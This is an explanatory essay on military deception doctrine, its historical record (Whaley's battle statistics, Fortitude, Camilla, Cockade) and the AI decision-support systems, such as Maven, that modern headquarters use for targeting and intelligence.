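# Military deception and AI planning systems in command and intelligence

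## What military deception is and where AI sits in a headquarters

Military deception is the practice of deliberately misleading an enemy decision-maker so that he acts, or fails to act, to the deceiver's advantage. Commanders have practised it since antiquity, and their methods have included dummy tanks, false radio traffic, double agents and diversionary attacks. The United States armed forces have doctrine and specialist planners for it. Over the past decade, headquarters have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse information about the enemy. Software now picks out vehicles in drone video, merges reports from many sensors onto one map, summarises intelligence and ranks options for a strike. Anyone trying to mislead a commander who uses such tools has to get a false picture past the software or cause the software to produce one. The deceiver may also be able to use similar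 software to plan the deception.

Under the definition in the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a deceiver must cause specific actions or inactions that help his own mission, not just a false belief. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the Central Intelligence Agency, separate three aims that build on one another: to condition what the target believes, to influence what he then does, and to benefit from it. They observe that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first aim. They also distinguish deception from lying, because a person can lie without being believed.

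The deception target is the person whose decision the deceiver wants to change, usually a commander with the authority to move particular forces. The deception story is the false account of plans or forces that the target should come to believe. A channel, which American manuals call a conduit, is any route by which information reaches the target, such as a radar, an agent, a radio intercept or a data feed. An enemy radar and the analyst who reads it are therefore normally parts of a channel, not targets. In the same manuals, a filter is any point on the route where information gets combined, condensed or slanted.

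### Four common forms

A feint is a real but limited attack that draws attention from the main one. On the night of 17 August 1943, the Royal Air Force (RAF) bombed Peenemünde, the German rocket research station on the Baltic. The RAF had been sending Mosquitoes, which were fast light bombers, along one route to Berlin for some time, and eight flew it again that night. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 90-2*, an older manual on battlefield deception, they drew 203 German fighters to Berlin. The RAF lost 40 of the 597 bombers sent to Peenemünde, and one postwar German account claimed it might have lost 160 more without the feint.

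A demonstration is a show of force that stops short of contact with the enemy. German exercises in 1941 came close to this. To hide preparations for invading the Soviet Union, German staffs pretended they were about to land eight infantry divisions on the south-east coast of England, under a plan called Shark. Troops staged conspicuous parachute drops and beach assaults, and soldiers who couldn't swim got lessons. But the assault force had only 5 landing barges and 10 fishing boats, and the older U.S. Army manual lists Shark among the failures.

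To military planners, a ruse is a trick that exposes false information to the enemy's intelligence collectors. The law of war uses the word more broadly, for any lawful trickery. In North Africa both armies prized British "going maps", whose colours showed how fast vehicles could cross each stretch of desert. The British printed a false one that showed rough ground on the way round the ridge of Alam el Halfa, a natural stronghold, and easy ground straight towards it. They left the map in an armoured car for the Germans to capture, and the Germans advanced straight towards the ridge, over ground that was actually rough.

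A display is a static imitation of a force, a piece of equipment or an activity. It usually consists of decoys, which are objects or signals that imitate real forces or weapons. In 1944 the Allies simulated concentrations of troops in south-east England to suggest that their main invasion of France would come at the Pas de Calais, the shortest crossing, rather than in Normandy.

### Planning from the decision backwards

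American planners learn to choose forms like these late in the process. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* describes a deception as three steps the enemy goes through, "see, think, do". The target sees the event or misses it, decides whether it is genuine, and acts or holds back as a result.

Deception planning works backward from the result. The commander first states the advantage he wants for his own side. The planner turns this into something the enemy must do or not do at a particular time and place, and identifies the target, the person who could order it. He then works out what the target would have to believe to give that order, and writes a story to create that belief. Last, he decides what the target must see, and through which channels.

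Both American manuals use the example of an attack along a route called Axis Montana. The commander wants an overwhelming advantage in combat power there, so the enemy's armoured reserve must stay where it cannot interfere for the first 36 hours. In the rest of the chain, the target might be the enemy corps commander who controls the reserve. He would have to believe that the main attack will come further south, so he would be shown a feint there, bridging equipment parked behind it and radio traffic from a headquarters that does not exist.

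The order of the steps guards against the common mistake of starting with the belief. If the planner had done that, he might have convinced the corps commander of a southern attack, and the commander might have sent the reserve south at once, straight across Axis Montana.

The deception story should read like the enemy's own intelligence assessment, and most of its supporting evidence should be true. If the enemy might see something that contradicts the story, planners must hide it, write it into the story or knock out the channel that would carry it. Deception gets harder as the target has more independent channels and easier as the deceiver controls more of them, a rule known as Jones's lemma. Each false signal needs time to pass through the enemy's collectors, analysts and staff, and the enemy then needs time to act, so planners must estimate how fast the opposing headquarters works.

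### Ambiguity and misdirection

Daniel and colleagues distinguish two variants of deception. Ambiguity deception ("A-type") leaves the target unsure by multiplying the possibilities. Misdirection deception ("M-type") makes the target confident of one falsehood. Current American manuals use the terms ambiguity-increasing and ambiguity-decreasing deception.

The older U.S. Army manual explains the difference with a simple game. An attacker can strike one of two places, and the defender can guard only one. Without information about the attacker's choice, the defender guesses wrong half the time. If the attacker can make a third place seem plausible, the chance of an undefended attack rises to two in three, and with *n* plausible places it is 1 − 1/*n*.

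Misdirection in the same game means persuading the defender to guard the wrong one of the two original places. If *p* is the chance that he does, the attack succeeds with probability *p*, and misdirection beats an ambiguity deception with *n* threats only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. To beat one with three plausible threats, the attacker needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the lie will work. If *p* falls below one half, because the defender suspects a trick and guards the other place, the attacker would have done better not to try deceiving him.

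The game is a simplification, since real defenders split their forces and attackers cannot keep adding threats. The deception planners for the 1943 invasion of Sicily cut from their plan simulated threats to northern and western France and to two small Mediterranean islands. They feared that so many threats would be hard to believe, and that Sicily would stand out as almost the only place not under apparent threat.

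The choice also depends on the enemy commander. The 2019 U.S. Army manual recommends ambiguity against commanders who are indecisive or averse to risk, since they may delay or spread their forces thinly. Misdirection suits strong-minded commanders. It requires more knowledge of the enemy's intelligence system and usually relies on Magruder's principle that it is easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change it.

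For a nearly pure case of misdirection, Daniel and colleagues point to the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany passed off the build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. Stalin, who expected an ultimatum before any attack, was certain and wrong. (So the wider campaign worked even though Shark was a poor piece of theatre.)

Most large deceptions combine confusion and misdirection. Bodyguard, the Allied plan that covered the Normandy landings of 1944, threatened Scandinavia, the Balkans and other places to keep the Germans guessing. One part of it, Fortitude South, led them to expect an invasion at the Pas de Calais, where strong German forces waited for six weeks after the landings. The Germans still spread troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg, and Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way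 from confusion to full misdirection.

The effect of the other threats is less clear. Daniel and colleagues think they helped hold German troops in Norway and the Balkans. According to the older U.S. Army manual, however, Hitler would have kept his forces in Norway without any deception, because he thought of the country as his "zone of destiny".

### From sensor to decision

In 1944, a false picture of an army in Kent had to pass through people at every stage, from radio operators to photographic interpreters to staff officers. In an AI-supported headquarters, software does part of the work at nearly every stage. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, an American data-analytics company, builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the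 fullest public description. It draws heavily on official demonstrations and Palantir's own documents, so it is a better guide to what the system can do than to how often it goes wrong.

Suppose a drone films a row of vehicles under some trees. The drone is one of many sensors. In 2024, the version of Maven at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including satellites, radars and intercepted signals, and it has since added more. No staff could look at it all. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The AI's first job is therefore triage. It sorts the sensors' output, which largely determines what a person will ever look at.

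Recognition software does that sorting. Computer-vision models trained on large sets of example images find and label objects of military interest. In Maven, a yellow box appears around the vehicles on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. The models also count objects, such as vehicles in a car park.

The next step is sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one picture. Analysts used to consult separate systems that could not exchange data, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said that staffs spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the vehicles on a live map beside radar tracks and signals reports. Much of this is ordinary data engineering that involves no machine learning.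 It still matters to a deceiver, because a false vehicle on the shared map can reach everyone who uses the map.

The staff then has to interpret the vehicles in an intelligence estimate, its judgement of what the enemy has, where, and what he intends. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are used at this stage. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that such models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts to interpret what an adversary intends. Scientific American stressed that Claude, the model from the AI company Anthropic that first filled this role, summarised information and could not pull a trigger. That is true, but a summary is a filter in the doctrinal sense, and the commander may never see what it leaves out.

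A course of action is one of the candidate plans that a staff puts to its commander. The public evidence supports a narrower role for AI. When a user selects a target, Maven's recommendation software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Palantir showed an assistant proposing courses of action in a 2023 demonstration, but only to illustrate planned features. Batir says that language models can help to develop courses of action, but nobody has published an account of a commander adopting a campaign plan that a machine wrote.

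The last stage is the decision. In Maven, a person makes it, ordering the strike in the same interface and watching the result. How much judgment that person can exercise depends on the time available. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the Air Force's special operations forces, said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). That speed clearly helps the crew, but it also means a false signal may take effect within seconds, leaving the side being deceived less time to reconsider.

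The doctrinal idea of a deception target fits a little less well here. The target is still the commander, but if he approves a ranked list after a few seconds' review, the labels and summaries produced earlier in the process have already determined much of the decision. A deceiver may be able to rely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

### What armies use and what they have announced

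Project Maven began in 2017, when drones were filming more than analysts could watch. By 2026 the American military used the Maven Smart System in every combatant command (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

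The war with Iran explains much of the growth. American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February 2026, and the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Over 38 days the total reached 13,000, or about one target every four minutes. Cameron Stanley, the AI chief whose office runs Maven and a companion data platform, told Congress in May that the two systems had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He offered the figures as proof that the approach works, but they measure speed and volume and do not show how many of the 13,000 targets the software and its users identified correctly.

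On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that American officials have confirmed to several news outlets that the United States was involved, and that reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so how much the software was to blame remains unknown. The reports describe no deception, but if they are right, an old record led to a false belief early in the targeting process that nobody corrected before the strike, which is the result a deceiver tries to produce. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing procedures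 can speed up the error.

Maven used Claude as its language model in the war's opening campaign, even though the Pentagon had already announced that it would treat Claude's maker, Anthropic, as a supply-chain risk. In the days before the war, when the Pentagon made that announcement, Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports, citing a Pentagon official, that by September Maven had been running without Claude for months and its users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead. American forces also used Lattice, a system from the arms company Anduril that merges sensor data and supports autonomous operations.

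Much less is public about other countries. Israel has the longest record of reported use. According to The Washington Institute, it has for years used Gospel, Lavender and similar systems to fuse intelligence and recommend targets. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, say that Russia and China are also adopting decision-support systems, meaning software that sorts information, makes estimates or proposes options for a human who decides. They link to reports of a newly unveiled Chinese system for planning and coordinating mass air strikes and a new Russian system meant to improve decisions at the front. An unveiling shows intent and perhaps a working prototype, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese or Russian staffs rely on today. Ukraine's forces share a digital battlefield map called Delta, which gathers reports from drones, satellites and observers. Iran, which has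 no comparable system of its own, has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

American plans are also well ahead of American practice. Stanley listed several projects that were still in development or testing in May 2026. One, with the American command in Europe, would use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to support decisions in its headquarters. Another, Ender's Foundry, is a simulation environment for developing new tactics, where a machine might find a deception that no planner had thought of. The Pentagon's larger ambition is to connect every sensor and weapon across the services, but government auditors found in April 2025 that it had no framework to guide the work and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

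Militaries use AI every day to find and strike targets. Its use in judging what an enemy intends is newer and less proven, and its use in designing operations is still mostly planned. This raises two questions. How can an enemy fool these systems and the people who depend on them? And can a headquarters use the systems to fool an enemy?

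## How often deception has worked

Judging how AI changes military deception requires a baseline for how often deception worked on commanders who had no AI. Most of the figures in circulation go back to the American political scientist Whaley, whose *Stratagem* (1969) compared 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. He defined surprise as a sudden military action that the victim had not predicted, and deception as an act intended to mislead, whether or not it worked. Because surprise depends on the victim's perception and deception on the attacker's intention, he could examine how often they occurred together without building the answer into the definitions.

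Whaley tried to find every case of strategic surprise or deception that opened a war, a campaign or a major battle, and he counted 68. He added 47 smaller battles as examples of tactical surprise or deception, and 53 in which he had no specific evidence of either. By 1979 he had drafted a larger set of 232 battles in 20 wars, through 1973.

In 1980 an analysis sponsored by the CIA counted the results. Where one side used deception, surprise followed in 129 of 138 battles, or 93 per cent. Where nobody did, it followed in 27 of 86, or 31 per cent. (The two groups add up to 224, so eight battles dropped out of the count.)

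Surprise greatly improved a side's casualty ratio. Whaley excluded the most extreme tenth of the cases in his 1969 study and found that a side that achieved surprise inflicted 5.3 casualties for each one it suffered, against 1.1 for a side that did not. The ratio was 6.3 for surprise with deception and 2.0 for surprise without it. In five cases where deception surprised nobody, the ratio was 1.3, hardly better than with no deception at all.

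Battle outcomes follow the same pattern. Attackers lost 35 of the 59 operations they launched without surprise. Whaley also scored surprise from 0 to 5, according to how many things the victim got wrong: whether an attack was coming, when, where, how strong it would be and what form it would take. Attackers lost one of the 50 operations that scored 3 or more.

### Magruder's principle

Magruder's principle is that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing it, since a commander with a firm expectation tends to read ambiguous reports as support for it and discount reports that contradict it. The deceiver then only has to supply some confirming evidence and hide the clearest evidence against the belief. The Normandy planners had this advantage because they had learned from intercepted messages that Hitler already expected a landing at the Pas de Calais.

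The 1980 analysis tested the principle by dividing the deceptions according to whether the plan fitted the enemy's beliefs. Surprise followed in 106 of 110 cases (96 per cent) when it did and in 17 of 21 (81 per cent) when it did not.

This is real but thin support, because the comparison rests on eight failures, four in each group. If those eight had fallen at random among the 131 plans, four or more would have landed in the smaller group about 2 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But historians usually judge what a commander believed before a battle already knowing that the battle surprised him, and a surprised commander has nearly always believed something false. Some plans may therefore have counted as fitting the enemy's beliefs because they worked.

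Even the 81 per cent is far above the 31 per cent for battles without deception. Planners could apparently change an enemy's mind, though they may have tried only when they had unusually good channels to him.

*Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985), a U.S. Army major's thesis based on Whaley's data, describes two reports by Second World War deception planners, one from the Allied headquarters in Europe and one by the German general Hans von Greiffenberg. Both reports stressed secrecy, central coordination and a plausible story built from true details, but neither advised planners to exploit what the target already believed. Van Vleet suggests that the planners may have done so without identifying it as a method.

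### False alarms

A second piece of folk wisdom is that false alarms make a victim easier to surprise. Surprise occurred in 24 of the 26 battles with earlier false alerts and in 132 of the 198 without them, a gap of 26 percentage points. The gap shrinks when the battles are split by whether anyone used deception.

| | Earlier false alerts | No earlier false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All battles | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |
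| Deception used | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| No deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |

Deception was present in 23 of the 26 battles with false alerts, but in only 115 of the 198 others. Most of the raw 26-point gap therefore reflects deception, and about 6 points would remain if both groups had the same share of deceptions. Even those 6 points may be due to chance. If false alerts made no difference, there would still be a nearly one in five chance that none of the nine failed deceptions fell among the 23 battles with both deception and false alerts.

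The table does not show that false alarms have no effect. Conditioning, the repetition of false signals until the target stops reacting, is itself a form of deception. Where the attacker staged the alerts, splitting the battles by whether deception was used therefore removes part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure. The table cannot separate the effect of false alarms from that of deception, and with only three battles in the bottom left cell, no reanalysis of it could.

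Many of the false alarms were not staged. In Whaley's 1969 data, false alerts came before 17 of 102 surprises, and in at least five of those 17, some of the warnings had been accurate but the attacker had postponed. Nearly half of the operations he studied missed their original date, mostly because of weather or poor administration. Good sources, including the Soviet spy Richard Sorge, lost credibility with their own side just before they sent the warning that mattered.

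### Testing the record

Whaley wrote that the tactical cases and the battles with neither surprise nor deception were selected examples "of uncertain typicality", and that nobody could validly generalise from the set to other battles. The set is a convenience sample of cases he could find in published sources, and the way he searched those sources matters even more.

Only six cases came to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he recalled in the 2007 reprint, he began to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. He also treated very uneven casualties as a clue that deception or surprise had been present. These habits help in finding deceptions, but they bias the statistics. He searched harder for ruses in battles that ended in surprise, so he was more likely to miss a small ruse before a battle that did not. Some of the link between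 deception and surprise, and some of the link between surprise and casualties, must come from the way he searched.

Failed deceptions are also likely to be missing from the record. If the enemy never notices a dummy camp, or notices it and ignores it, there is no surprise for historians to investigate, and memoirs may not mention it. If only one failed deception in ten reached the record, there would be 90 failures instead of nine, and the success rate would fall from 93 to 59 per cent. That would still be nearly twice the rate of surprise found without deception.

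Another bias makes deception look less effective. Whaley described battles with neither surprise nor deception as "grossly under-represented" in his set. Adding the missing battles would lower the 31 per cent and widen the gap.

Counting surprise as success is also a problem. Under the American doctrine described earlier, a deception succeeds when the enemy does what the deceiver wanted. Surprise is only a step towards that, and a commander can be surprised for reasons unrelated to the deception. In 33 of the 108 operations with some surprise in the 1969 data, the side that launched the operation did worse than it had expected or lost.

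There is better evidence that deception causes surprise rather than merely accompanying it. Among 78 battles with one to four kinds of ruse, the victim got at least four of the five things wrong in 12 per cent. Among 16 battles with five to eight kinds, the share was 56 per cent, as one would expect if the ruses caused the surprise. But large operations leave fuller records, in which historians can find both more ruses and more mistakes by the victim. Whaley also conceded that generals who think deceptively might win for other reasons.

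Later researchers have done little to settle this. Van Vleet examined how deception related to victory, force ratios, casualties and ground gained, a better set of tests than surprise alone. He concluded that deception belongs in every tactical operation. But his thesis and the 1980 analysis both used Whaley's database, so neither independently confirms the other. In 2007 Whaley wrote that his book had inspired three substantial analyses but no true attempt to replicate it.

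Skeffington's more recent study, *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a new random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of military operations, against earlier estimates above 80 per cent. The way cases were selected could explain such high estimates. In Whaley's strategic list, 57 of 68 cases (84 per cent) involved deception, but a battle needed surprise or deception to be listed at all. Random selection removes that problem, but the sources still leave out small or failed ruses, so the new range may be somewhat low. A sample of 40 battles is also too small to give a much narrower range.

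Skeffington's result covers how often commanders use deception, not how often it works, but it still changes what an intelligence analyst should infer from a surprise. In the 224 battles counted in 1980, deception was present in 129 of the 156 surprises, or 83 per cent. If armies instead use deception in 30 to 53 per cent of operations, and still achieve surprise 93 per cent of the time with it and 31 per cent without it, deception would be present in only 56 to 77 per cent of surprises. The other surprises would come from secrecy, speed or the victim's mistakes.

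### What an AI system could learn from these cases

Deceivers exploit an analyst's preconceptions, so in 1969 Whaley proposed a procedure, run by computer or by hand, that would search an enemy's military posture for patterns at random. It would then compare each pattern with everything the enemy was capable of doing and pass the best matches to analysts for checking. Such a search would start without expectations. A program trained on past deceptions loses this advantage because those cases give it preconceptions.

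A couple of hundred battles is also a tiny training set by the standards of modern machine learning, and the useful part is smaller still, because only nine of the 138 deceptions failed to produce surprise. A program that predicted surprise for every deception would be right in 93 per cent of cases without having learned anything about why deceptions fail, which is what a planner most needs to know.

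Small data sets also contain meaningless patterns. In the 1969 data, attackers achieved surprise in 12 of 14 operations launched on a Friday but in only 12 of 25 launched on a Sunday. Whaley had no explanation and called the implied advice curious. Software fitted to the same table would have no basis for discounting the pattern and might well recommend attacking on Fridays.

Case selection creates a calibration problem, meaning that the probabilities a system reports do not match how often things happen. A warning system that started from Whaley's strategic list would assume deception in 84 per cent of operations and report it too often. One that used the random sample would start at roughly half that rate. Neither rate comes from the kind of war the system would have to judge, in which drones fly overhead and commercial satellites photograph the front.

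Testing AI systems on past deceptions has a similar weakness. If a language model was trained on published history, its training data probably includes accounts of how the famous ones ended. If it detects the deception in a summary of the evidence from June 1941, it may only be recalling the answer. Developers could disguise the names and places, or use unpublished exercises and archives, but the best-documented cases are also the easiest to recognise.

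The hardest problem is that the enemy can read the same history. A weather model can learn from old storms because storms do not react to forecasts. A commander who knows Magruder's principle can treat evidence that confirms his expectations as a warning sign, and a deceiver who knows this can mislead him by showing him the truth. The success rate of 106 in 110 comes from battles fought before anyone had published the figure. There is little reason to expect the same rate against an enemy who has seen the figure or whose software uses it.

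## How a deception is run, and how it fails

The high success rates in Whaley's battles do not show how the planners achieved them. Historians have enough records of Operation Fortitude, the cover plan for the Normandy landings, to follow it from the first statement of its aim to the German decisions at the end. Two earlier deceptions went wrong. In Operation Camilla (1941), the Italians believed the British story but reacted in a way the British did not want. In Operation Cockade (1943), the Germans mostly did not believe the story.

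### Fortitude: the aim and the story

Planners first decided what they wanted the enemy to do. In July 1943 the London Controlling Section, a secret staff that coordinated British deception from Churchill's underground war rooms, submitted a plan called Jael. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Overlord Cover Plan* (2024) recounts that Jael became Bodyguard after many revisions. Bodyguard was meant to get the enemy "to make faulty strategic dispositions", that is, to keep his troops in the wrong places.

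Rein's *Weaving the Tangled Web* (2018), a U.S. Army collection of case studies, shows how planners set a specific goal for Operation Fortitude, the Normandy deception. General Eisenhower's staff estimated that the invaders would need 14 days ashore before they were strong enough to attack out of the beachhead. Fortitude had to keep the Germans from massing against them during that time.

Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defence of northern France, already had about 18 divisions around the Pas de Calais and only five in Normandy. He had allotted one of the six armoured divisions in northern France to Normandy. The main task of Fortitude South was therefore to persuade the Germans to leave their forces where they were.

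The Calais story had two phases. Before the Normandy landing, the planners wanted the Germans to expect the invasion in the second half of July. After it, they wanted the Germans to think the landing was a diversion, meant to draw their reserves away before the main attack at Calais. The planners set the imaginary attack 45 days after the Normandy landing, on 21 July.

An earlier draft had aimed only to camouflage the build-up in south-west England. Colonel David Strangeways, the deception chief of the invading army group, thought that both unrealistic and insufficient. He instead presented the Germans with a second army group.

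### The invented army and its channels

The First United States Army Group (FUSAG) had a real commander, General George Patton, whom the Germans respected and feared. Bacon (1998), in *Second World War Deception*, counts 150,000 imaginary FUSAG soldiers in eastern England, in nine American and two Canadian divisions. Some of FUSAG's units were real. They passed through Patton's command on paper and then quietly moved to the true invasion force.

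Radio operators supplied much of the evidence. A force of about 1,200 men spread across south-east England and imitated the radio traffic of division, corps and army headquarters. At first they followed a script. Later they sent lightly edited copies of real messages, while the units that had written the originals used telephone lines and couriers. When a real division left for the south coast, a small radio team often stayed behind and kept transmitting in its name. English Heritage's *D-Day Deception* describes signallers at Dover Castle working in shifts around the clock without knowing what the coded messages meant.

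There was less physical evidence. Dummy landing craft made of scaffolding tube, canvas and empty barrels sat in harbours and estuaries around Dover. Allied aircraft dropped about four times as many bombs around the Pas de Calais as around Normandy and flew twice as many photographic missions there, because concentrating on Normandy would have pointed to the real beaches.

Double agents gave the Germans the most detailed part of the story. MI5, the British security service, had caught every German agent in the country and recruited many of them to send false reports. John Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised them, later wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*). The agents were Hitler's main source on Allied plans in the west, and he sometimes read reports that the Allies had written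 only two days before.

The most important double agent was a Spaniard, Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo. He began deceiving the Germans on his own. According to *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), he spent nine months in Lisbon and sent 39 invented reports "from England", using a map, a guidebook and a dictionary of military terms. The British then took him on and gave him a network of 27 invented sub-agents. If the Germans caught a false report, Garbo could blame a sub-agent and drop him. Another double agent, a Polish air force officer code-named Brutus, claimed to be a liaison officer at FUSAG headquarters and to be describing its troops at first hand.

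MI5 had spent years building the agents' credibility with true but harmless facts. The British once had an agent report that a warship was sailing to Gibraltar, after confirming from decrypted messages that no submarine could catch it. German spies in Spain then saw the ship arrive. The handlers also split the story between agents and let German analysts piece it together, because people tend to distrust a secret that arrives complete.

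By May 1944 German intelligence believed the Allies had 79 divisions in Britain. The Allies had 52, and FUSAG accounted for most of the difference.

### Feedback and the German reserves

British codebreakers could read messages that the Germans had enciphered on their Enigma machines. Through this intelligence, called Ultra, the deceivers could see how the Germans judged each lie. Tavares calls the result a closed loop, a term from control engineering for a system that measures its own effect and corrects itself. The committee wrote a false report, and an agent sent it to his German controller. The controller radioed his assessment to Berlin, and the high command passed it on to units in the field. The British intercepted these messages, then dropped or explained away what the Germans doubted and developed what they believed.

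German questionnaires to the agents were a second form of feedback, because each question showed the British what the Germans did not know. Decrypts also gave the British evidence about the network as a whole, since none revealed a German agent in Britain whom MI5 did not already control.

On 5 June, the day before the landing, Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, told his forces that invasion was not imminent. Some of the surprise was luck. A storm was blowing in the Channel, and the Germans had lost their Atlantic weather stations, so they could not foresee the short break that Allied forecasters had found. Rommel had also gone home on leave.

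In the early hours of 6 June, Garbo sent a truthful warning that the invasion fleet was on its way. The British had timed the message to raise his standing with the Germans but arrive too late to help them. His German controllers were not listening, as County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024) notes, but he still got credit for sending it.

The decisive moment came on 9 June, when Hitler ordered the Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Pas de Calais, to move against the Normandy beachhead. According to Bacon, Ultra revealed the order, a double agent then reported that FUSAG was preparing to land at Calais, and Hitler reversed the order on 11 June. This account may be slightly too simple, because Tavares dates Garbo's best-known warning to 8 June, before the order, so the British may not have written it in response to the decrypt. A later decrypt of a Garbo message, displayed by Google Arts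 & Culture, showed the Allies that the German high command had accepted the story.

The Fifteenth Army waited for Patton until 25 July, four days after the date of the imaginary attack. Bacon counts 19 divisions, some under strength, that the Germans held back in Belgium and the Netherlands. When Patton turned up in Normandy with a different army, Garbo told the Germans that the diversion there had gone so well the Allies had decided to exploit it.

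The figure of nineteen divisions overstates what Fortitude achieved. Rommel's plan tied many coastal divisions to their own sectors, and Allied bombers had wrecked the bridges and railways between Calais and Normandy, so some of those troops would have stayed or arrived late even without the deception. The reversed order is better evidence than the total, because it concerns forces that Hitler had decided to move and then did not.

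The evidence that Fortitude North, a parallel feigned threat to Norway, worked is weaker still. The Allies invented a Fourth Army in Scotland, and the Germans kept 12 divisions in Norway, but they had also kept 12 there in 1943. Tavares adds that the German radio interception units in Norway had moved to Finland to work against the Soviets, so nobody was listening to some of the false traffic. The agents' reports did reach Berlin. The Allies could not have told from the number of divisions alone whether the radio traffic or the agents' reports had worked, or whether either had.

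### Camilla: the wrong reaction

Diamond writes that on 13 November 1940 General Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, asked London for an officer to run a deception section. He got Dudley Clarke, a lieutenant colonel known for his originality. Camilla was Clarke's first major operation.

Wavell planned to attack Eritrea, an Italian colony on the Red Sea. Clarke's task was to make the Italians think that the attack would come further south-east, in British Somaliland, which Italy had occupied the previous August. The British hoped that the Italians would send troops there and so weaken Eritrea's defences.

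The encyclopedia article *Dudley Clarke* records that the deception fooled the Italian leadership completely. But the Italians apparently did not think Somaliland was worth defending, and they moved their troops from there to Eritrea, where the British were about to attack.

Clarke concluded that a deceiver should care about what the enemy does, and that what the enemy thinks matters only as a means to that. He taught this to other deception officers for the rest of the war. Camilla also gave him the experience he needed to build the organisation that ran deception across the Mediterranean, according to War History Online's *Dudley Clarke*.

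The 1980 analysis for the CIA that counted Whaley's battles includes the maxim that a deception can have subtle, unwanted side effects, which planners should look for in advance and reduce where they can. The maxim is named after "The Monkey's Paw", a short story in which wishes come true with terrible consequences.

Planners can follow this advice by assuming, for each story, that the enemy believes it and listing everything he might then do. He might reinforce the threatened place, abandon it, attack first or wait. Wavell's staff seem to have considered only reinforcement. The same exercise shows why Fortitude South was a safe design. If the Germans believed in a Calais landing, they might hold their troops there, which would help the Allies, or move more there from Normandy, which would help them more. They might also bomb the dummy landing craft, but the Allies would lose only decoys.

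Fortitude still carried one risk of this kind, because an enemy who believed in 27 extra divisions might decide that his whole western front was too weak and bring in forces from elsewhere. Bodyguard's threats to Norway and the Balkans gave the Germans reasons not to move troops out of those places. They kept 22 divisions in the Balkans, though partly because of Yugoslav and Greek partisans.

Deceptions can have welcome side effects. While Garbo was still inventing reports in Lisbon, he described a large convoy from Liverpool to Malta, probably without intending to divert submarines, and Ultra showed the German submarine command preparing to intercept it.

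### Cockade: no reaction

Cockade was a set of three deceptions for the late summer and autumn of 1943. The Allies wanted to hold German divisions in western Europe, away from Italy and the Soviet front. They also hoped to draw the German air force into a large battle over the Channel on favourable terms. Both aims specified what the enemy should do, so Cockade avoided Camilla's mistake.

Starkey, in early September, simulated a British and Canadian landing near Boulogne. Wadham simulated a follow-up American landing by 13 divisions at Brest, in Brittany. Tindall threatened Norway with five real divisions camped in Scotland.

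The planners could not get the forces they needed to make Starkey look real. They asked the American Eighth Air Force for 2,300 heavy-bomber sorties in 14 days. Its commander, General Eaker, objected that his crews had flown only 5,356 in the previous eight months. The request was more than seven times their normal pace. Headquarters cut the request to 300. The crews eventually flew 1,841, many of them from new units still in training. The planners also wanted two battleships in the fleet as bait, but the Royal Navy refused to risk them.

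Wadham's problem was worse because Brest lay beyond the range of Allied fighters based in Britain, and the Germans knew that nobody would land an army there without air cover. The army's operations staff called Wadham "a very weak plan" but kept it because it supported Starkey.

The Germans barely responded. When Starkey ended with a fleet of 30 ships off Boulogne, neither the German navy nor the air force came out, and the Germans had not sent extra reconnaissance flights beforehand. They moved ten divisions out of northern France, the opposite of what the Allies wanted. Tindall looks more successful because the 12 divisions stayed in Norway, but there is little evidence that they would otherwise have left. Air Marshal Harris, who commanded the British bombers, called Cockade "at best a piece of harmless play acting".

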